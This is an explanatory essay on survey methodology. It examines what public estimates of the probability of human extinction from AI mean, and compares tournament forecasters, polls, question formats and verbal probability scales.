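# What lay estimates of the probability of human extinction mean, with AI as the main case

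## The survey figures and the terms needed to read them

Researchers and pollsters now regularly ask the public how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction, and some ask for a number. Most of those who answer are lay respondents, meaning people with no training in forecasting and no specialist knowledge of AI. Their estimates are often well above those of forecasters with strong track records. Readers cannot tell from these estimates alone whether the public is frightened, sees something the forecasters miss, or is bad at percentages.

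In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and put the same questions to superforecasters, domain experts and 912 college graduates, who were surveyed alongside the tournament. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, and domain experts are specialists in the risk in question. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% for the graduates, 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

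On AI, these graduates' estimate was about five times the superforecasters' and a third below the experts'. A headline writer could use these figures to portray the public as either over-anxious or complacent, depending on the comparison group. "Five times" also sounds larger than a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

### What the XPT asked, and of whom

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). They gave probabilities for disasters from nuclear weapons, biological agents and AI, and made forecasts on dozens of shorter-range questions. Each participant first forecast alone and was encouraged to write down reasons. The organisers then sorted people into teams, which argued over the forecasts and wrote up the best case for the team's median and for plausible higher and lower figures. The organisers offered money for persuading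 others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other.

Extinction in the XPT meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so a few survivors would not prevent it. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for catastrophe by 2100 as 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. A survey respondent who reads "extinction" and pictures a war or plague that leaves most people alive could answer 9% and match the superforecasters' median for catastrophe, although their median for extinction is 1%.

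The graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, answered only some of the tournament's questions. They did not work in teams or spend months debating, and nobody collected their reasons. Their 2% was therefore produced differently from the 0.38%, even where the questions were worded the same.

The experts surveyed may also be unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, part of which treats preventing human extinction as a leading priority. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the specialists who agreed to spend months on such a project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That is a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, the finding that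 the public is less worried than the experts partly reflects which experts took part.

The graduates' 5% can be compared with two of their other answers. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that their median year for human extinction was 2500, and their median for the number of people still to be born, from 2023 onwards, was 9 billion. If extinction is as likely as not by 2500, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 11%. That is twice what the graduates said, which is a tolerable gap for questions this odd. Their answer on births fits less well. At the present rate of roughly 130 million a year, 9 billion births take about 70 years, so the last would come in the early 2090s, some four centuries before 2500. Continuing at that rate until 2500 would give about seven times as many births as the graduates' median. The forecasters were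 also inconsistent, but their medians for future births fall short of the same calculation by a factor of only three to four. Nine billion is also not far from the number of people alive at one time, and perhaps some respondents answered that question instead. Without their reasons one can't tell. The mismatch suggests some caution about treating the 5% as the product of a worked-out view of the future.

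### Other surveys of the public

The XPT's public sample gave fairly low figures, but *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) reports much higher ones. In June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%.

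That median is more than seven times the XPT graduates' 2%, for nearly the same question with the same end date. The XPT sample consisted of graduates, while Jamie E and Moss adjusted their results to represent all US adults. They fitted a model of how answers vary with age, education, party and other traits, used it to predict the answer of each kind of person, and weighted each kind by its share of the population. This corrects for who answered, but not for how people understood the numbers they gave. The surveys were also run in different years, and the 2023 questionnaire presented a recent statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Anyone who read that just before choosing a number had been told, in effect, that credible people take the possibility seriously. How much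 each of these differences contributed to the gap is unknown.

The gap can also change direction, with the public giving a lower estimate than experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which gathers forecasts from all three groups, about a much smaller disaster than extinction, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a probability of 35% from the public, 62% from the median AI expert and 70% from the median superforecaster.

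| Survey | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT public survey, 2022 | 912 college graduates, largely UK and US | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 2% | – |
| Jamie E and Moss, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults, weighted to the population | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), May–June 2026 | Members of the public | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (not extinction) | 2050 | 35% | – |

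Many polls offer answer options in words instead of numbers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters called extinction from AI likely. That figure is a share of voters, not a probability of extinction, so it does not belong in the table.

### Probabilities, medians and means

A subjective probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely a person thinks an event is. Two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either having made an arithmetical mistake, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with one another. For example, nobody can coherently think extinction from AI is more likely than extinction from any cause, or extinction by 2050 more likely than extinction by 2100. Probabilities are also usually checked for calibration, which means that about one in ten of the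 events to which someone gives 10% should happen. This check can't be done for human extinction, because it requires many events, while extinction can happen only once and nobody would be alive afterwards to score the forecast.

One can write a probability as a percentage or as a 1-in-X chance, where X is 1 divided by the probability. So 2% is 1 in 50, 15% is about 1 in 7, and 0.38% is about 1 in 263. Some writers call the 1-in-X form "odds", but strictly, odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 1-in-50 chance means odds of 1 to 49. The difference hardly matters for tiny probabilities. Percentages and 1-in-X chances express the same quantity, but people may give different answers depending on which form a survey uses. When the institute went back to its public sample with examples of rare events and a 1-in-X question, the median for AI-caused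 extinction was 1 in 30 million.

The median and the mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people) can be far apart on questions like this one. In the 2023 survey, the most common answer was around 1% and 13% of people answered exactly zero, yet the mean was 26%. Eleven invented answers show how this can happen: 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 15, 30, 50, 50, 60 and 75%. The most common answer is 1%, the median (the sixth answer) is 15%, and the mean is 26%. The mean is higher than the median because the highest answer is 60 points above the median, while no answer can be more than 15 points below it. Jamie E and Moss warn that the average may mislead, and recommend showing the whole distribution.

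When answers are given as 1-in-X chances, the average also depends on whether the analyst averages the probabilities or the values of X. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the mean of their probabilities is about 5%, or 1 in 20. Averaging the two values of X instead gives about 1 in 500,000. With an odd number of respondents, the median avoids this problem because the same person's answer is in the middle either way.

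### What the superforecasters' figure is good for

We can't assume that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right and that higher estimates are wrong. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within about two years, and that skill may or may not carry over to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about as accurate as the specialists on 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Part of the difficulty is that small probabilities take many cases to check. To tell whether 0.38% or 3% is right, we would want something like a thousand comparable cases, in which the first estimate implies about 4 events and the second 30, and no such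 collection exists for extinction.

The superforecasters' figure is still a useful comparison. It comes from people who are used to small probabilities and who had months to consider the question, a reason to be careful, and opponents to answer. When a lay sample gives a very different figure for the same wording and time horizon, the difference needs explaining. The lay figure could be too high, the superforecasters' could be too low, or the lay respondents may not have been reporting a probability.

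### Four readings of a high answer

Someone who types "15" into a survey box may believe it. If so, she has some picture, perhaps a vague one, of how AI might end humanity, and 15% expresses how seriously she takes it. Her answer should then stay about the same when the question's format changes, fit with her other answers and have some bearing on what she does or wants done. Some evidence counts against this for many respondents. In the same survey that produced the 15% median, 68% of US adults said that they worried at most a little in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Jain found that a quarter of voters both called extinction from AI likely and did not put AI among their top two issues. Such low concern makes sincere belief less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because people set aside remote dangers that they feel unable to affect, and a voter may think extinction likely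 at some distant date and still care more about this year's rent.

She may have misused the scale. She thinks the event is "possible, but very unlikely", and 15% feels low to her because most percentages she meets in ordinary life, such as those in election forecasts, lie between about 5 and 95. She would be surprised to learn that 15% is close to the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Jamie E and Moss caution that respondents may not grasp what their ratings imply. The most striking sign of this is that the median fell to 1 in 30 million in the follow-up survey, although the examples of rare events given with the new question may also have lowered answers. A general drift towards the middle of the scale would not explain the LEAP result, however, because it could move a belief of 70% towards 50% but not past it to 35%. On that question the public probably did disagree with the forecasters,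 or had a different sort of event in mind.

A third respondent, who types "50", may mean that he has no idea rather than that extinction has a 50% chance of happening. An analyst who includes his answer in the average would then be treating it as an estimate when it isn't one. Using the median only partly solves this problem. If both fifties in the eleven invented answers above mean "don't know", removing them lowers the median from 15% to 5%.

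The number may instead express a feeling. A person may give a high figure because she dreads extinction, or because she distrusts AI companies and wants the government to restrain them. Her answer would then change with her mood or politics, and might not change if new evidence made extinction less probable. A very low answer can also express a feeling, as when someone enters zero out of contempt for the question. It is hard to tell from the XPT figures alone whether an answer expresses a feeling or a sincere belief, since someone who is frightened of extinction may also believe it is likely.

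A sample can contain all four kinds of respondent, and some respondents may be of more than one kind. For example, someone might be unsure, a little scared, and have little practice thinking in fractions of a per cent.

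## How percentages, odds and scales change the answer

The XPT graduates gave much lower estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question differently. In a follow-up survey, people from the same public sample first saw ten events with known or well-estimated probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X", and did the same for other risks.

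The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% (1 in 20) in the first survey to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Estimates of catastrophe were also much lower. At least half of the respondents put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 1 in 30 million or less, so a few unserious answers can't explain the drop.

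Anyone weighing the cost of prevention against the lives at stake needs the ratio between the two AI medians, because the fall of just under 2 percentage points looks small. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of human extinction means 160 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen), while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270.

The new answers also reverse the comparison with the superforecasters. On AI, the graduates' median had been above the superforecasters' 0.38%, but now it was about 114,000 times smaller than that figure. The superforecasters answered in percentages, and the follow-up survey doesn't show how much their answers would have changed in another format. So it isn't fair to compare a lay estimate in one format with an expert estimate in another.

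The graduates' view of AI's share of the risk hardly changed with the answer format. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages (2% against 5%), and half of it when they answered as 1-in-X odds. Ratios of medians may not match the ratio in any one person's answers. Still, the similarity suggests that respondents had some idea of how the two risks compare and much less idea of how large either one is.

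### Is the lower figure the real belief?

Very small probabilities are hard to report on a percentage scale, though this doesn't establish that the 2% is an accident of the scale or that 1 in 30 million is what people really think. Someone who thinks that AI could conceivably wipe out humanity, but almost certainly won't, has few suitable answers between 0 and 100. Zero rules the event out, 1 already means 1 in 100, and anything between them needs a decimal point. To report 1 in 30 million, she would have to type 0.0000033, and most people have never had a reason to write a percentage like that.

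Survey instructions may not help respondents express very small probabilities. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the public whether AI systems will ever have experiences of their own. Its instructions correctly explained what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and added that anything below 50% is less likely to happen than not. That may be enough for a question where most answers are far from 0% and 100%. For extinction, the same instructions would give respondents no reference point between 0% and 50%, a range that includes both 1 in 3 and 1 in a billion.

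In a comment on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), Stan Pinsent says he thinks people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round. His reason is that people so rarely think about chances of one in a hundred million that 0.001% seems small enough for anything. He says he could be wrong, but if he's right, errors mostly make estimates too high, and a format that makes tiny numbers easy to write should bring estimates closer to what people believe.

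The follow-up survey gave respondents both a new format and a list of examples, and the list alone could have lowered their answers.

One way it could have done so is through anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a well-known 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%, even though the number on the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the United Nations.

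A percentage scale can anchor people too. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely might start from a familiar low number, such as 5 or 10, and not go far enough below it. She may also take a researcher's choice of a 0 to 100 scale as a hint that sensible answers are spread across it.

In the follow-up, the anchors were much lower. The two medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are close to the newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president. A respondent with no figure in mind could have decided that extinction must be less likely than anything on the institute's list of examples and typed a somewhat larger X. A different list might have produced a different guess.

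However, respondents could also have learned from the examples. A person who said 2% in the first survey was, without noticing, calling extinction from AI 6,000 times as likely as a person's death by lightning. Once she sees the lightning figure, she may decide she never meant that and lower her answer for a good reason. Anchoring and learning would both lower the estimates, so we can't tell from the medians how much each contributed.

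The graduates' median extinction year of 2500 doesn't fit 1 in 15 million either. If the yearly risk is constant, that year implies an 11% chance of extinction by 2100, which is more than 1.5 million times larger. A constant risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would give humanity an even chance of surviving another 800 million years or so. Someone could consistently give both answers by expecting nearly all the danger to come after 2100, and 2500 is a round number that may have been a guess. But anyone who rejects the 5% as a by-product of the question and accepts 1 in 15 million still has to explain the mismatch.

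Perhaps many of these graduates thought extinction very unlikely but had no figure in mind until the survey asked for one. They may then have produced a number in whatever format it offered. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was an estimate they already held, and a better format would not have revealed one. Asking can also change the judgement itself. Morris notes that people mostly treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once prompted to think about it.

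Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in a podcast interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). He was talking about the tournament's figures for experts and superforecasters, which he thinks could be too high or too low. The warning applies at least as strongly to people who had never forecast anything before.

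### An experiment to separate the format from the examples

To find out what lowered the answers, a researcher would need four groups. Each would get either a percentage question or a 1-in-X question, with or without seeing the reference events first. The institute's two surveys cover only two of these combinations.

| Question asks for | No reference events | Reference events shown first |
|---|---|---|
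| A percentage | First survey: 2% for AI-caused extinction | Missing |
| A 1-in-X chance | Missing | Follow-up: 1 in 30 million for AI-caused extinction |

The researcher would assign new respondents to the four groups at random. In the institute's surveys, the people who gave 1-in-X answers came from a sample that had already been asked the question in percentages, and some may have thought about it since. Random assignment would remove that difference. The percentage group that sees the examples should see them as percentages (50% for the coin, about 0.0003% for lightning and 0.00001% for the newborn) so that its members don't get both formats at once.

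If the format alone caused the fall, the 1-in-X question would give a median near 1 in 30 million even without examples, and the examples would make little difference to the percentages. If the examples alone caused it, people who saw them and answered in percentages would also give tiny numbers. Both could also contribute. Suppose, with invented figures, that the format alone lowered the median from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, a factor of 1,000, and the examples alone lowered it to 1 in 30,000, a factor of 600. If neither changed the effect of the other, together they would lower it by a factor of 600,000, as in the institute's surveys.

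This calculation has to use ratios. In percentage points, each of the two invented effects would account for almost the whole fall from 2% to nearly zero, so adding them would lower a figure of 2% by almost 4 points, which is impossible.

Together, the format and the examples might also lower estimates by more than the product of their separate effects. A respondent who sees "1 in 10 million" next to a 1-in-X question can easily go lower by typing 20 million. If she sees "0.00001%" next to a percentage box, she has to count zeros to go lower, and might give up and type 0.1.

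Two more groups could test whether the examples inform people's answers or anchor them. Both groups would answer in the 1-in-X format, but one would see a list that stopped at fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (about 1 in 100), while the other's list would go down to 1 in 10 million. If each group's median fell just beyond the end of its list, the lists would be acting as anchors. If both groups gave about 1 in 30 million, the institute's low figure would look much more like a belief, or at least like an answer people could give without being led to it.

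Nobody appears to have published this experiment for human extinction. Morris wrote in 2023 that the institute was testing new ways to ask about tiny probabilities, including asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. The institute also planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about very rare events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Simulated worlds could show which format gives answers nearer the truth, which the four-group experiment can't do because it only tests why the answers differ.

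The answer also matters for policy. Morris mentions that some advocates of the precautionary principle, the view that society should guard against serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain, argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. Those figures differ by a factor of 1,000, while the graduates' answers differed by a factor of 600,000. Applied to those answers, the argument would have a policymaker use 2%, even if most of that figure resulted from asking for a percentage. That seems too quick, because an unreliable answer should make us doubt the high figure as well as the low one.

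### How people misread 1-in-X chances

Researchers who want respondents to use small numbers have good reason to consider the 1-in-X format. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) review research on presenting numbers to the public. They note that frequencies (so many cases among so many people) may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, since percentages that small need decimals. But they advise against asking readers to compare chances such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because some people look only at the second number and conclude that 1 in 700 is the greater risk.

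In a survey that asks for the chance of extinction as 1 in X, people who think a larger X means a larger risk would appear less worried than they are. Someone who is very worried about AI might type 10 million to give a big number, and the analyst would record one of the lowest probabilities in the sample. The institute's medians are weak evidence that most respondents didn't do this. The median X was larger for extinction caused by AI than for extinction from any cause, as it should be, because AI is only one of the possible causes. If most respondents had made the mistake, we might expect the reverse. A substantial minority could still have made it, and a survey can check by asking each respondent which of two 1-in-X chances is greater.

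The format can also change how risky a probability feels. Schneider and colleagues report that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal. This could help explain the low 1-in-X answers. Someone with a faint worry may accept 0.1% as suitably small but find 1 in 1,000 alarming, and keep adding zeros until the chance feels remote enough. However, this evidence concerns people reading probabilities, not producing them. A difference in how 5% feels also seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold change in answers.

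Extinction raises another difficulty, because there is no population to count. For lightning, "1 in 300,000" means that one person in 300,000 is killed by it. There is only one humanity, so a 1-in-X chance of extinction has to mean that humanity dies out in one of X imagined futures. A respondent who has just read about lightning deaths and newborns may still be thinking about people, and answer as if the question were about a particular person's chance of dying.

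The arithmetic of the 1-in-X format also favours low answers. If X must be a whole number, respondents can say 1 in 1 (100%), 1 in 2 (50%) or 1 in 3 (about 33%), but nothing between 50% and 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of extinction would have to enter 1.43, and will probably enter 2. X has no upper limit, and every extra zero divides the probability by ten. A typing error that would change 5% to 6% in a percentage box can change 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million here. Scattered errors like this have little effect on the median, but it would shift if many respondents used "one in a million" or "one in a billion" as figures of speech.

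Schneider and colleagues recommend giving readers frequencies with the same denominator, such as 5 in 100 and 3 in 100. A survey could similarly ask how many of 10 million possible futures end in extinction, so that a larger answer would always mean a larger risk. But the researcher would have to choose the denominator, and that choice could influence the result. Schneider and colleagues also report that people find "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20". A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% would have to write 200,000, and might be reluctant to give such a large number.

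### Scales that magnify the range below 1%

A researcher can instead keep the percentage scale and make more room at its lower end. On a 10-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, the range from 0% to 1% takes up one millimetre. Woloshin and colleagues proposed a scale in 2000 with a magnifier that enlarges this range and offers more answers within it (described in Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018, *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*). Respondents can then mark a chance well below 1% without writing decimals.

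Gurmankin and colleagues objected in 2005 that the magnifier biases answers towards low probabilities. If a large part of the picture shows chances below 1%, respondents may infer that their answer belongs there. The institute's reference events raise much the same worry.

In 2011, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer tested a version that avoids this. Respondents first answer on an ordinary line from 0% to 100%, and only those who choose a value between 0% and 1% get a follow-up question with the enlarged range. Nobody sees the magnified part before giving a low answer, so it can't draw people down from higher ones. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, this two-step procedure led fewer people to answer 0% and produced finer distinctions below 1%. The answers also better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. This last result matters most, because it means the extra detail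 reflected differences between respondents and wasn't just noise.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman then ran a larger experiment with 5,366 people from a Dutch national panel. They randomly assigned respondents to type a percentage in an open box, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or click on a line with a magnifier that opened around the point they chose. The magnifier covered half a percentage point on either side of that point, so it didn't favour any part of the scale. The questions were about health, including the chance of dying in the next ten years and of getting flu with or without a flu shot. Both visual scales produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100% than the open box. Answers in all three formats were related to people's health and behaviour, such as whether they had had a flu shot, and where the formats differed, the visual scales did slightly better.

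This is good evidence that the form of a question affects the answers, and that a visual scale can improve them, at least for events that people know from their own lives. But it covers a much narrower range of probabilities than the institute's follow-up. The visual scales recorded answers to two decimal places, so the smallest chance above zero was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A respondent who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million would have had to choose between zero and a figure 3,000 times too high.

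The two-step procedure has a different limit, because it helps only people whose first answer is 1% or less. These include the 13% of US adults in the 2023 survey who put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, some of whom might have chosen a small positive number if they had seen the magnified range. But the median XPT graduate said 2%, so at least half of the sample gave 2% or more. If they gave the same first answers on a visual line, they would never reach the magnified range, and the median would stay at 2%. The procedure would also miss anyone among them who used 2% or 5% to mean "hardly any chance".

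Pinsent suggests first asking respondents for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on), then letting them narrow their answer. Everyone would see the small probabilities, including people who would otherwise have typed 2%, and nobody would have to write a row of zeros. The researcher would still have to decide where the list ends. If it ran to 1 in a billion, most of the options would be below 1 in 1,000, and a respondent who had no idea and so picked one near the middle would give a chance of about 1 in 30,000.

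## Turning verbal answers into numbers

Many recent polls about AI and extinction offer words instead of percentages or 1-in-X chances, so respondents don't have to write decimals or compare denominators. But a reader who wants to compare the answers with the superforecasters' 0.38% has to decide what number each phrase stands for, and some of the questions were not about probability.

### Likelihood, risk and concern

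The simplest questions ask how likely extinction is. In May and June 2026, 27% of respondents answered "likely" to Jain's question. Android Central reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity".

The second figure is almost twice the first, though the polls were only about seven months apart. The gap may be partly because one poll covered registered voters and the other all adults, or because some people think AI could "destroy humanity" and still leave survivors. The phrase "somewhat likely" may also matter. If it means a better than even chance, then more than half of Americans gave a probability above 50%, so the median was above 50% too. Yet when Jamie E and Moss asked for a percentage in 2023, the median was 15%. Opinion may have changed in two years, and the 2023 question covered only the period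 up to 2100. A more plausible explanation is that many people who would answer 15% or 20% would also choose "somewhat likely" to say that the danger is real.

Other polls ask how large a risk AI poses. Public First, a London polling firm, asked 2,064 US adults such a question online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

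In ordinary use, "risk" can mean either the chance that something bad happens or that chance combined with how bad it would be. In the second sense, a 1% chance of human extinction is a far larger risk than a 1% chance of losing a phone. Commentators on the Politico poll replaced "risk" with "chance" or "odds" without noting the change. Landymore writes that about two-thirds of the public see at least a "moderate" chance of destruction, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* introduces the poll as one about the odds of extinction.

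News reports also differ on the wording of the top answer. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore reports that the same people are almost certain that AI *could* do it. These are very different beliefs, since someone can be certain that lightning could kill her and still put the chance that it will at 1 in 300,000.

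Even a difference between two groups in the same poll is hard to interpret. The Blaze breaks the answers down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Kamala Harris and Donald Trump voters chose the top answer equally often (17% each) and "moderate" almost equally often (29% and 27%), but 26% of Harris voters and only 17% of Trump voters saw a "significant" risk. Harris voters may think extinction is more probable, or both groups may have much the same probability in mind, which more Harris voters would call "significant".

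A third kind of question measures how concerned people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

None of these answers implies a probability. One person may put extinction at 1% and be very concerned, because 1% is a lot when everyone would die, while another may put it at 20% and hardly worry. The question is also ambiguous, so some respondents will say how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, and others will say how terrible it would be. The wording "could potentially threaten" also allows a respondent to be concerned about a threat that she fully expects humanity to survive.

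The wording also makes it hard to tell whether concern has risen. In 2023, YouGov found 18% of US adult citizens very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, a total of 46%, compared with Quinnipiac's 73%. YouGov had reworded an earlier version of its question so that respondents didn't have to assume AI could end humanity. The results hardly changed, which suggests that small changes of wording don't always matter. But "ending the human race" is a much stronger phrase than "potentially threaten human survival", and YouGov's respondents could say that the outcome was impossible. Ten per cent did, and theirs is the only answer in the poll that can be turned directly into a probability, which is zero. A later YouGov survey asked about technology in general and found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race. The rise from 46% to 73% could reflect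 more fear, a milder question or both.

Some polls cited in the same news stories don't ask about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. The newest poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, is about the pace of AI development and government policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% think development is too fast and about eight in ten call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone who expects AI to cause deadly accidents but gives no thought to extinction could agree with all of this.

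### What numbers people attach to words

Researchers have tried to find out what words for likelihood mean by asking people to put numbers to them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz averaged the results of 20 such studies, covering 52 expressions, and other researchers still use these averages as norms. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compare language models with these norms, and note that different populations broadly agree on what most of the words mean.

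"Possible" is the exception, because its average is about 37% but few people seem to mean that. Some use the word for anything that isn't ruled out and others for something that may well happen, so answers cluster near zero and near 50%. For example, the average would be about 37% if three in ten people meant 5% and seven in ten meant 50%. A poll in which people say that extinction from AI is "possible" therefore mixes people who think it very unlikely with people who give it about an even chance.

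Petridis and colleagues calculate that the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" in the norms add up to 85, not 100, so subtracting one from 100 does not give the other. If "likely" stood for 70%, "unlikely" would stand for 15%. An analyst who subtracted 70 from 100 would get 30%, twice the probability that people who said "unlikely" had in mind.

Even a good average hides how much individuals differ, and organisations that report uncertain findings have tried to reduce the differences by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a chance of 90% or more. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a 2009 study in which David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand such terms as intended. Participants read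 sentences from IPCC reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each term was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and a third saw the numbers next to the words in each sentence.

Readers who saw numbers inside the sentence came closer to the intended meanings, gave narrower ranges and were less likely to answer near the middle of the scale than the other two groups, including the group with the table. Budescu and colleagues later found the same advantage in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

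This left open whether the words were contributing anything. Mandel and Irwin therefore added a group that saw only numbers. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the US, first saw the scale that NATO prescribes for intelligence reports:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highly likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | 60–90% |
| Even chance | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Highly unlikely | Less than 10% |

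Half of the people in the words-only group saw the terms without the percentages. Everyone then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Depending on the group, an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, gave the matching range of percentages, or did both. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to mark the probability they thought the analyst had in mind.

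Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given the word alone made a best estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69% of those given numbers alone and 69% of those given both, so adding the word to the numbers did not improve accuracy. In the words-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, which means that about half of the readers took hardly any information from the forecast. Much of this came from people who answered almost exactly 50%, who made up 37% of the words-only group, 9% of the group given both and 6% of the numbers-only group. When Mandel and Irwin excluded them, both medians moved into the correct ranges, but estimates in the words-only group were still nearer the middle than those in the numbers-only group.

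The numerical groups had an easy task because the range stayed on the screen while they answered. Three in ten still missed it, which suggests that some people take online surveys carelessly. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because each would have included inattentive people. Seeing the scale's percentages beforehand made no clear difference to the best estimates of people who then got only a word.

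The experiment resembles reading a poll more than answering one, because the participants were interpreting somebody else's words rather than choosing words for their own beliefs. Working out what "likely" meant in Jain's poll is harder, though, because each voter could use the word in her own way, while the participants were interpreting one analyst who used one published scale.

A scale like NATO's would also be of little use for extinction, even if everybody followed it. Its lowest category, "highly unlikely", would cover all the XPT medians for AI-caused extinction, from the domain experts' 3% to the graduates' 1 in 30 million.

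### The same word for a worse outcome

People also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. "Likely" suggests a higher chance for rain in Manchester than for an earthquake there, because rain is more common. In 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton reported that severity matters too, so a phrase may receive a higher number when it refers to a more serious illness. Severity and rarity are hard to separate because the worst events tend to be the rarest, and rarity lowers the number. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner varied how harmful an event was without changing how common it was. Readers still gave the same phrase a higher number when the outcome was worse.

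Readers may expect people to soften bad news. A doctor who calls a dangerous condition "possible" might be sparing the patient's feelings, so the patient assumes the chance is higher than the word suggests. Readers may also reason that a careful speaker would mention a disaster only if the chance were worth worrying about.

Mandel and Irwin found no difference between readers told that half of the civilians would survive and readers told that half would die. This suggests that grim phrasing alone is not enough to produce the severity effect. It isn't evidence against the effect itself, because both descriptions refer to the same outcome.

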